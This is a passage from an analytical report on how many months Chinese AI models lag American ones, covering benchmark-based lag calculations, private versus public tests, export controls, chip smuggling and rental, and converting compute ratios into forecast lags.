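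Moonshot's admission that its new model trailed two American ones deserves considerable weight because it went against the company's commercial interest. Ball's praise for Kimi K3 also went against his employer's interest in appearing far ahead. However, American companies can benefit from a strong Chinese rival, because it gives them an argument against regulation at home.

Lin's pessimism is similarly ambiguous. He called the question "dangerous" because speakers at such an event are not supposed to be negative about everything, which suggests he was being candid. But the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry, and a pessimistic forecast supports that case.

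Lin is more reliable when he describes his own work. He said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that meeting delivery requirements used up most of his team's computing power. People who work with Chinese hardware are similarly useful sources. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a Chinese AI conference, put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Both observations concern things the speakers see directly, though neither is a forecast of AGI.

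A publisher's interests may also bias the estimates it reports. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in October that the performance gap was around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which puts the Chinese model 28 percent lower. Bias could explain the difference between these percentages, but so could different tests or newer models.

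Sacks and 80,000 Hours have opposing aims but give similar figures. Sacks uses a US lead of six to nine months to argue that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and worries about AI risk, puts China's lag at about six and a half months and argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. Their agreement suggests that neither has adjusted its figure much to suit its argument, unless both took it from the same source.

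### Comparing earlier forecasts with events

Estimates of the American lead have swung with each model release. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead, which some experts estimated at three years or more in 2022, shrank to months after DeepSeek R1 and then seemingly to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Chow discloses that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.

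Two days earlier, the same newspaper's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". But Ball compared the model's coding to American models that were already several months old. By November, Ahmed was reporting that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

The gap may really have grown during those four months, but the July estimates look too low. Estimates from the week of a major release deserve less weight than later ones, because few people have tested the new model and competitors have not yet responded.

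Later evidence has also gone against some pessimistic claims about China. In January, Tang suggested that the gap might be widening. By June, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that America's lead might be at its smallest in over a year. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, thought the lead was steady and saw evidence that it was not widening as some had expected. Tang's June prediction that China would match Fable 5 before Musk's date could not yet be scored in November, because Ahmed's figures from that month compare a Chinese model with the newer Fable 5.2.

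Vague claims are hard to score even in hindsight. About a week before the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Kimi K3 made that claim look doubtful, but it fell short of the best American models, so SemiAnalysis could still say it was right.

Few of these speakers have made enough dated forecasts to calculate a track record. Lin said that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in three years. He declined to predict. The transformer remained dominant, and he later regretted not pushing harder for a chip designed around it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was also cautious about the race in July 2026, telling Chow, "I don't think anybody truly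 knows what's going on."

### Counting shared evidence once

The most common figure for the current gap is about six months, but many of the people who cite it may be relying, directly or indirectly, on Epoch AI's index. Ahmed cites Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same range, 80,000 Hours says six and a half months, and the Western experts in the *New York Times* say around six.

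If the errors in n estimates have an average correlation of r, and the estimates are equally reliable, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With four estimates and a correlation of 0.8, that is 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2. A forecaster who treated them as four separate confirmations would be far too confident. The correlation here is a guess, but it is clearly well above zero.

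The same applies to the repeated reports of Lin's 20 percent, which all come from a single answer he gave. The two translations of that answer may come from the same Chinese transcript, so their agreement is weak evidence about his exact words.

ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. This estimate adds something new by separating what Chinese laboratories can do alone from what they can do with a leader to copy, but it still depends on the shared estimate of today's gap.

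### What institutions conclude

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics, concludes that the United States has a "meaningful overall lead", but a narrower and more fragile one than most people think. It compares the two countries on policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, socioeconomics and military security. The evidence includes data-centre capacity, investment and a US government chart of model performance.

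The overall scorecard rates each area on a scale from American to Chinese advantage. The bank describes these ratings as qualitative judgements, and they include no probabilities or estimates in months. The bank does give a number on a narrower question. Its analysts expect that a Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, will not threaten the Dutch market leader ASML for at least a decade.

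JPMorganChase also says that the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. Ihle concluded nearly the opposite, finding that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The two are partly measuring different things, since the bank is interested in whether a cheaper model is good enough for most customers and Ihle in how capable the model is. Ihle's comparison is more relevant to forecasts of AGI.

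The bank's customers need advice on investment and political risk, so the overall balance between the countries matters more to them than which one builds AGI first. A country could lead in most of the seven areas and still reach AGI second.

Other institutions also focus on parts of the problem. RAND's forecasting platform publishes probabilities for training compute and leaderboard positions rather than for who reaches AGI first. CNAS examines how much Beijing wants AGI, and Carnegie has studied where Chinese companies train their models. JPMorganChase, citing an article by Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Biden administration assumed that a Chinese AGI could have irreversible consequences. That assumption concerns the stakes and doesn't address how likely China is to be first.

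Participants at the Perry World House meeting called the AGI race ill-defined. Several speakers said that companies and investors had incentives to intensify the rhetoric about it, as had happened with cyber security a decade earlier. The meeting's report recommends tracking quantities such as monthly training computation, the energy secured for data centres and access to critical minerals. Outsiders could check these quantities, though they would not show who will reach AGI first.

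Qian points out that many claims about China's progress mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. A Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, for instance, is evidence of what the government wants but only weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories will be able to do.

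## Measuring how far China is behind today

Calculating a lag in months takes three steps:

1. Take the best Chinese model available on a given day and note its score.
2. Find the date on which an American model first reached that score.
3. Count the months from that date to the given day.

Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 2023 to December 2025, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It counts from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. The gap was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

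Epoch does not seem to have updated this comparison in 2026, but it has published newer scores. Applying its rule to the scores as of 1 September gives a lag that averaged about six months from January to August 2026 and ranged from 4.4 to 7.8 months.

The ECI suits this method because it puts models from different years on one scale. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form,

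expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model's ECI is the capability estimate that best fits all its benchmark results. Models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and success on a hard benchmark raises the estimate more than success on an easy one.

### The lag of a single model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.3. That is between the scores of two American models that each set a record, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). There are several reasonable ways to estimate China's lag from this.

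| American reference point | Date in 2026 | Lag on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score higher | 5 March | 4.4 months |
| A straight line between the two models | 18 February | 4.9 months |
| Epoch AI's trend line for frontier models | 10 February | 5.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, the last American record that K3 beat | 5 February | 5.3 months |

The choice of reference point changes the measured lag by less than a month, while uncertainty about K3's score has a larger effect. Epoch's 90 percent interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag is 7.1 months at the bottom of the interval, where the first American model to score higher was GPT-5.2 Pro, and 2.8 months at the top, where it was GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores also change as new test results come in. Soon after K3's release, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it.

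The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. By 1 September, K3's lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9, although neither K3 nor GPT-5.4 Pro had changed.

These figures look backward, to when the United States was at China's present level. For a forecast of AGI, it is more useful to know how long China takes to reach a level that the United States has just reached. Epoch's scores show this for the levels that China has already matched:

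| American model | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

Thirteen American reasoning models each set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. By 1 September, Chinese developers had matched ten of them, taking between 3.8 and 9.4 months, with an average of 6.5. GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were still unmatched, and matching them could raise or lower the average.

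For levels that China has not reached, the forward-looking lag is a forecast. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That estimate used K3's preliminary score, which was almost two points lower than in Epoch's later figures, so the date may be somewhat late. The estimate also relies on a score for Mythos Preview that was converted from Anthropic's version of the index.

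### Why an eight-point gap can be four months or seven

Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the ECI. At that pace, an eight-point gap is worth

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

But when Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026, it found an average gap of eight points and an average lag of only four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times, using a random resample of the benchmark results each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so it can qualify even if it is probably a little worse.

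Suppose an open model released in May beats a closed model from December in 60 percent of the recalculations and a closed model from February in 8 percent. Under Epoch's rule, the open model counts as matching the February model, so the lag is three months. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model to have the higher best estimate, it would match only the December model, and the lag would be five months.

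Under the stricter rule, Epoch's average rises from four months to six. The remaining month may be mostly due to rounding. A gap of 7.5 points rounds to eight but converts to 6.4 months, which rounds to six. The frontier also advances unevenly, so its average pace over two years will not exactly match its pace over a five-month period.

The 5 percent rule helps identify the newest closed model that an open one might plausibly equal. The six-month figure is a better estimate of the lag. Epoch's comparison of the two countries is closer to the strict rule, since the one-point shortfall it allows equals only 26 days of progress at the current pace.

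### Percentages and index points

The Stanford AI Index's 2.7 percent gap is the 39-point difference between the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena in March 2026, expressed as a share of a rating. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing which answers users prefer. To convert the 39 points into months, a forecaster needs to know when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating.

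The same applies to the 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October. But in June, Hindustan Times reported both a percentage and a lag. Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on average across the benchmarks used by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in February, about four months earlier.

Two indexes can give different gaps even after conversion into months. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind at its release on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. It is weaker at advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

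Moonshot's own results also cover only a selection of benchmarks. It published results on 35, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the tests, and none of the 35 covered long documents or cyber security. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on rankings for front-end coding and text, where K3 did well.

The Artificial Analysis index is a reasonable guide to how useful a model is to a business. The ECI is a better guide to AGI, which requires ability across nearly all cognitive work. The choice of index also affects long-range forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trends on both, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

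Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring the gap on any single scale. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they argue that each benchmark belongs to the period in which researchers designed it and stops being informative once most models do well on it. They use separate tests for three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each new era, open models caught up with the first leading closed model in half the time they had taken in the previous era.

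Three eras give only two comparisons, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. But the article describes a pattern that is important for forecasting, in which the gap opens when an American laboratory makes a breakthrough and closes as others copy it. An average over several years mixes these phases.

### Public and private tests

Ihle puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that most published estimates are too low. Developers can train on published questions, or on similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may do this without meaning to. Epoch gives the same reason for thinking that its estimate of the lag between open and closed models is too low.

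Estimates of how far GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is behind US models vary greatly depending on the test. In the table, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and the ECI figure is derived from Epoch's September scores.

| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's exam of office work | At most 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's main index | About 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber-security tasks | 4 months |
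| AISI's simulated computer networks | Just under 7 months |
| ECI | 6.9 months |
| WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks | About 7 months |
| SimpleBench, a private test of common sense | 12 months |

Chinese models do not always do worse on unfamiliar questions. Artificial Analysis released the office exam a few days after GLM-5.2 came out, so Zhipu could not have trained for it, yet GLM-5.2 beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5.

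In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated a DeepSeek model and found a gap similar to Ihle's on private tests, according to Hindustan Times. In a forum thread about the evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter said that DeepSeek's model might be well tuned for public benchmarks but weaker in general, or that the US government might be reporting that American models do best on tests that only it can run.

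That objection applies to any private test, because the secrecy that keeps developers from training on the questions also keeps outsiders from checking them. Ihle, who works outside the US government, found a similar lag, which makes the second reading less likely.

The cyber-security results come from AISI and Epoch. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

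AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and not at the frontier when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. They may still be more relevant to AGI, which would have to carry out long projects without help.

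AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber-security version of the ECI. The lag may have grown again after the April jump, although AISI and Epoch used different tests.

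Epoch found a similar lag of about seven months in a different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. That benchmark is small, with 60 photos of three pieces of furniture.

### Unreleased models

Public scores use release dates, whereas the race to AGI depends on when each laboratory has a working system. The two are related as follows:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

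Holding time is how long a laboratory has a model before the public can use one of similar capability. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected partners gained access on 7 April, and the public could use Fable 5, which had a similar score, from 9 June. The holding time was therefore about three and a half months. If a Chinese laboratory releases a comparable model six months after Fable 5, and two weeks after finishing it, that laboratory is about nine months behind Anthropic.

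This example may be extreme. Anthropic was unusually cautious with Mythos, and its staff may not have been using the final version in February. For American models in general, scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing might add about a month to the lag.

A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how much the correction can matter. The post first put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored a two-month-old Claude model on Artificial Analysis's index. It then raised the estimate to about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. That comparison mixes two issues, since Mythos was both unreleased and much stronger than K2.6, but the correction is in the right direction.

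Much less is known about the models that Chinese laboratories have not released. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, which suggests that its models are taking longer to finish, not that it has a secret lead. A Chinese company or government laboratory could still have a stronger model than any it has released, and these tests would not detect it.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for China

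AISI's lag figure, Epoch's four-month figure and Epoch's cyber-security figure all compare open-weight models with closed ones. News reports often treat them as comparisons between countries, as NDTV did when it presented AISI's study as a sign that China was catching up. This introduces little error for the first eight months of 2026, because the leading open models on the ECI were all Chinese.

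The lag of open models is a less reliable guide to China's lag in earlier years. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models had lagged by three months on average since 2023, while Chinese models lagged by seven months over almost the same period. Part of that difference comes from the rules for deciding when a model has caught up, and part comes from American open models. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was ahead of every Chinese model in Epoch's data when it came out in July 2024.

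The substitution can also make China's lag look too long, because some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba has offered earlier models in its Qwen Max line only through its own service. Its Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model on the ECI from 19 May to 16 July 2026. A comparison limited to open weights would have left it out and overstated the lag by about three weeks. The error would grow if more Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

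### The lag in late November 2026

In late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, where OpenAI, Google and Meta also had models ahead of K3.1 Pro. Ahmed notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. The 18-point gap therefore can't be compared directly with gaps from the summer. Converting it into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the revised index.

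Ahmed's figure of up to nine months is a projection. He starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and argues that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. He also cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch measured cyber-security skills.

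Ahmed expects newer American models such as Fable 5.2 to have widened the gap. They widen it in points, but they do not immediately change the backward-looking lag in months, which depends on when the United States passed China's current level. That lag will grow later if China takes longer to match these models than it took to match earlier ones.

Epoch's September scores give a rough way to calculate the lag at the end of November. It depends on the ECI of the best Chinese model by then:

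| Best Chinese score | First American model to score higher | Lag on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| 157.3 (no better than Kimi K3) to 158.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March | 8.9 months |
| 158.6 to 161.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 7.3 months |
| 161.7 to 162.4 | Fable 5, June | 5.7 months |

Released Chinese models plausibly trail American ones by five to ten months, and the best single estimate is about seven. That figure is close to Epoch's long-run average, to the average time Chinese developers have needed to match American records, and to the recent results on cyber security and furniture assembly.

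The lower end allows for a strong score from Kimi K3.1 Pro and for the tests on which Chinese models have come closest. An estimate of one or two months would require giving most weight to tests of office work and coding. The upper end reflects Ihle's private tests and the chance that Chinese progress has slowed since July. The whole range should be a month or two higher for the models laboratories have in house, because American companies seem to hold back their best models for longer.

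## Export controls and the gap in computing power

Computing power strongly affects whether China's lag of about seven months grows or shrinks before AGI arrives. Forecasters rely on it more than on talent or ideas because models have improved steadily with training compute, and analysts can count chips and learn of new factories years before they open.

Computing power limits both the size of the largest training run and the number of experiments researchers can run to find better methods. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 and that a comparable effort could take millions by 2030. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

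The third limit is on the number of AI workers. A country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good system. If those copies do AI research, the country with more chips also improves its models faster.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, RAND's Lennart Heim compared AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many. Heim therefore expected Chinese models to match the best American ones that year, while China stayed far behind in total computing capacity. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index, but Heim was right that a chip shortage hurts a whole industry more than it hurts one training run.

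### The controls since 2022

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A revision in October 2023 dropped the connection-speed criterion and restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs far fewer operations per second but has plenty of memory, so it runs trained models well.

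In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. News of the plan had leaked in July, and according to Heim, Chinese firms had used the time to stockpile enough for the next few years.

The United States reversed its policy on the H20 chip within months. It blocked sales to China in April 2025, after more than a million of the chips had gone there in 2024 and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). In August it agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were pressing companies not to buy the chips, according to Thubron's *DeepSeek R2 model delayed after Nvidia hardware was replaced with Huawei chips*.

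The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. In January 2026, new licensing rules made it possible to sell the H200 to China. Congress was moving to restrict remote access that same month, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reported that Beijing had not yet approved the H200 purchases.

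The November 2026 rule targets computers that Chinese firms rent abroad. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that it followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, according to the National Law Review. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

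The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips per customer. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five and a half months to perform the 4.2×10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into training Kimi K2 Thinking. They would need more than 50 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A Chinese firm could therefore still rent enough chips under the threshold to run useful experiments, but not to train a frontier model.

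The first reported effects are on release dates. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed's article for Tom's Hardware goes further than Reuters by attributing the existing delay to reduced access to chips.

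Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent computing power overseas. According to one unnamed person, the company expects that in the worst case, where it loses all foreign computing power, the time between its major releases would grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. American officials will review applications one by one. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

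### Each country's share

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is growing. The American share was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the world average.

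These shares are based on where the hardware is, not who uses it, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share. Analysts who try to measure all the computing power Chinese firms can use express it in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak operations per second by those of an H100.

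Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's AI computing power without comparing notes beforehand. One counted chips from every source and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, added up the work that Chinese AI systems do and arrived at 2.8 million. Their agreement is limited reassurance because the demand-side estimate depends on the share of chips in use. It starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment. The analyst's own range of 10 to 30 percent gives a total from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

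The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a higher and apparently later figure. Its study puts the number at 4.6 million for 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The forecast does not seem to account for the November rule, since the institute called for tighter limits on rental in the study.

Official data leave the size of the gap in computing power uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound on the country's computing power because China discloses so little.

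The largest individual sites are easier to observe, partly because satellites can photograph them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, already has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so the estimates here are old. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* gave a 73 percent chance of a credible report of such a run by the end of the year. The market has little trading, and an automated trader bought "yes" partly on the basis that DeepSeek-V3 had reached 15 to 30 percent of the threshold,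 although the figure it quoted for that model is only 3 percent of the threshold. The run must also take place inside China, which would exclude a model that Alibaba trained in Singapore.

### Smuggling, rental and stockpiles

Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The true total is probably higher, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Customs records give the estimate some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

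In one large leak, a Chinese proxy company obtained for Huawei about 3 million chip dies, rather than finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Heim estimates that these dies were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. Huawei could keep assembling AI chips from the dies and from memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled, long after the rules forbade new purchases.

Of the ways Chinese firms get around export controls, renting computing power abroad is the hardest to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. The upper figure counts all the computing power on the world market that they could have rented. The Institute for Progress estimates 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

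The Carnegie Endowment suspects that Chinese companies also rent computing power inside the United States but prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. According to Reuters, the November rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so it does not restrict rentals inside the country.

### Converting computing power into months

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute is where the leader was a year ago. In general,

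lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth).

The formula overstates the lag if both countries have access to the same methods. A year ago the United States had worse methods as well as less compute, so a Chinese laboratory with today's methods and a fifth of today's American compute would build a better model than last year's American one. If better methods make each operation 2.6 times as productive every year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and a fivefold deficit in compute puts China only seven and a half months behind.

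The table applies both versions to several comparisons. The lowest ratio comes from *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), which cites older Epoch AI shares of 70 and 15 percent and a RAND estimate of up to a tenfold gap in high-performance clusters. The 16-fold ratio is the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American advantage in training compute.

| Comparison | American advantage | Lag from compute alone | Lag if methods also improve |
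|---|---|---|---|
| Older national shares | 4.7× | 11 months | 7 months |
| National shares since 2022 | 7.2× | 15 months | 9 months |
| High-performance clusters | 10× | 17 months | 11 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14× | 20 months | 12 months |
| Training compute | 16× | 21 months | 13 months |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 120× | 36 months | 22 months |

Nearly every estimate of the lag based on computing power is longer than the measured lag of about seven months, so Chinese laboratories do better than these estimates predict. The Institute for Progress also converts its 16-fold ratio in computing power into a lag of 13 months, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. It concludes that distillation recovers about half of that lag, leaving six and a half months.

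The two halves are consistent, since six and a half months is also the usual estimate of today's gap. But published research, hiring and companies' willingness to devote most of their chips to one model could each account for part of the difference. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference to distillation will overestimate the effect of blocking it.

A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to the largest training run it can manage. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, only 128,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are in a dedicated training cluster. American chips are similarly split among several rival laboratories, which also use them to serve hundreds of millions of users.

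The conversion may understate the lag because the count of H100-equivalents ignores memory, software and the connections between chips, all of which tend to be worse on Chinese hardware. These features matter most for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The faster growth in agent capacity came mainly from newer chips that China cannot freely buy.

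The lag would also lengthen if training compute grew more slowly. Global sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If training compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold deficit would mean a lag of 21 months instead of 12.

### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls say that the restrictions widened the American lead but act with a delay. Chips keep working for years, so Chinese laboratories could train on hardware they bought before each rule took effect. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. But if computing needs grow fivefold a year, a stockpile that meets all of a laboratory's needs today will meet only a fifth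 of them next year.

The rising American share of new computing power fits this account, but higher American spending also contributes. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026 and the main Chinese ones $102 billion. That 7.5-fold difference is close to the difference in computing power since 2022. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want, but American ones would probably still be well ahead.

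Critics reply that the controls forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. SAN reports that domestic chips' share of China's AI chip market rose from almost nothing before 2023 to more than 40 percent. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

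Market share in China is weak evidence of Chinese chipmakers' success, because Washington has restricted Nvidia, their main competitor, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of the chips Nvidia can still sell there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Moonshot's position in November 2026 is stronger evidence, because a person with knowledge of the company said that computing capacity inside China could not replace what Moonshot rents abroad.

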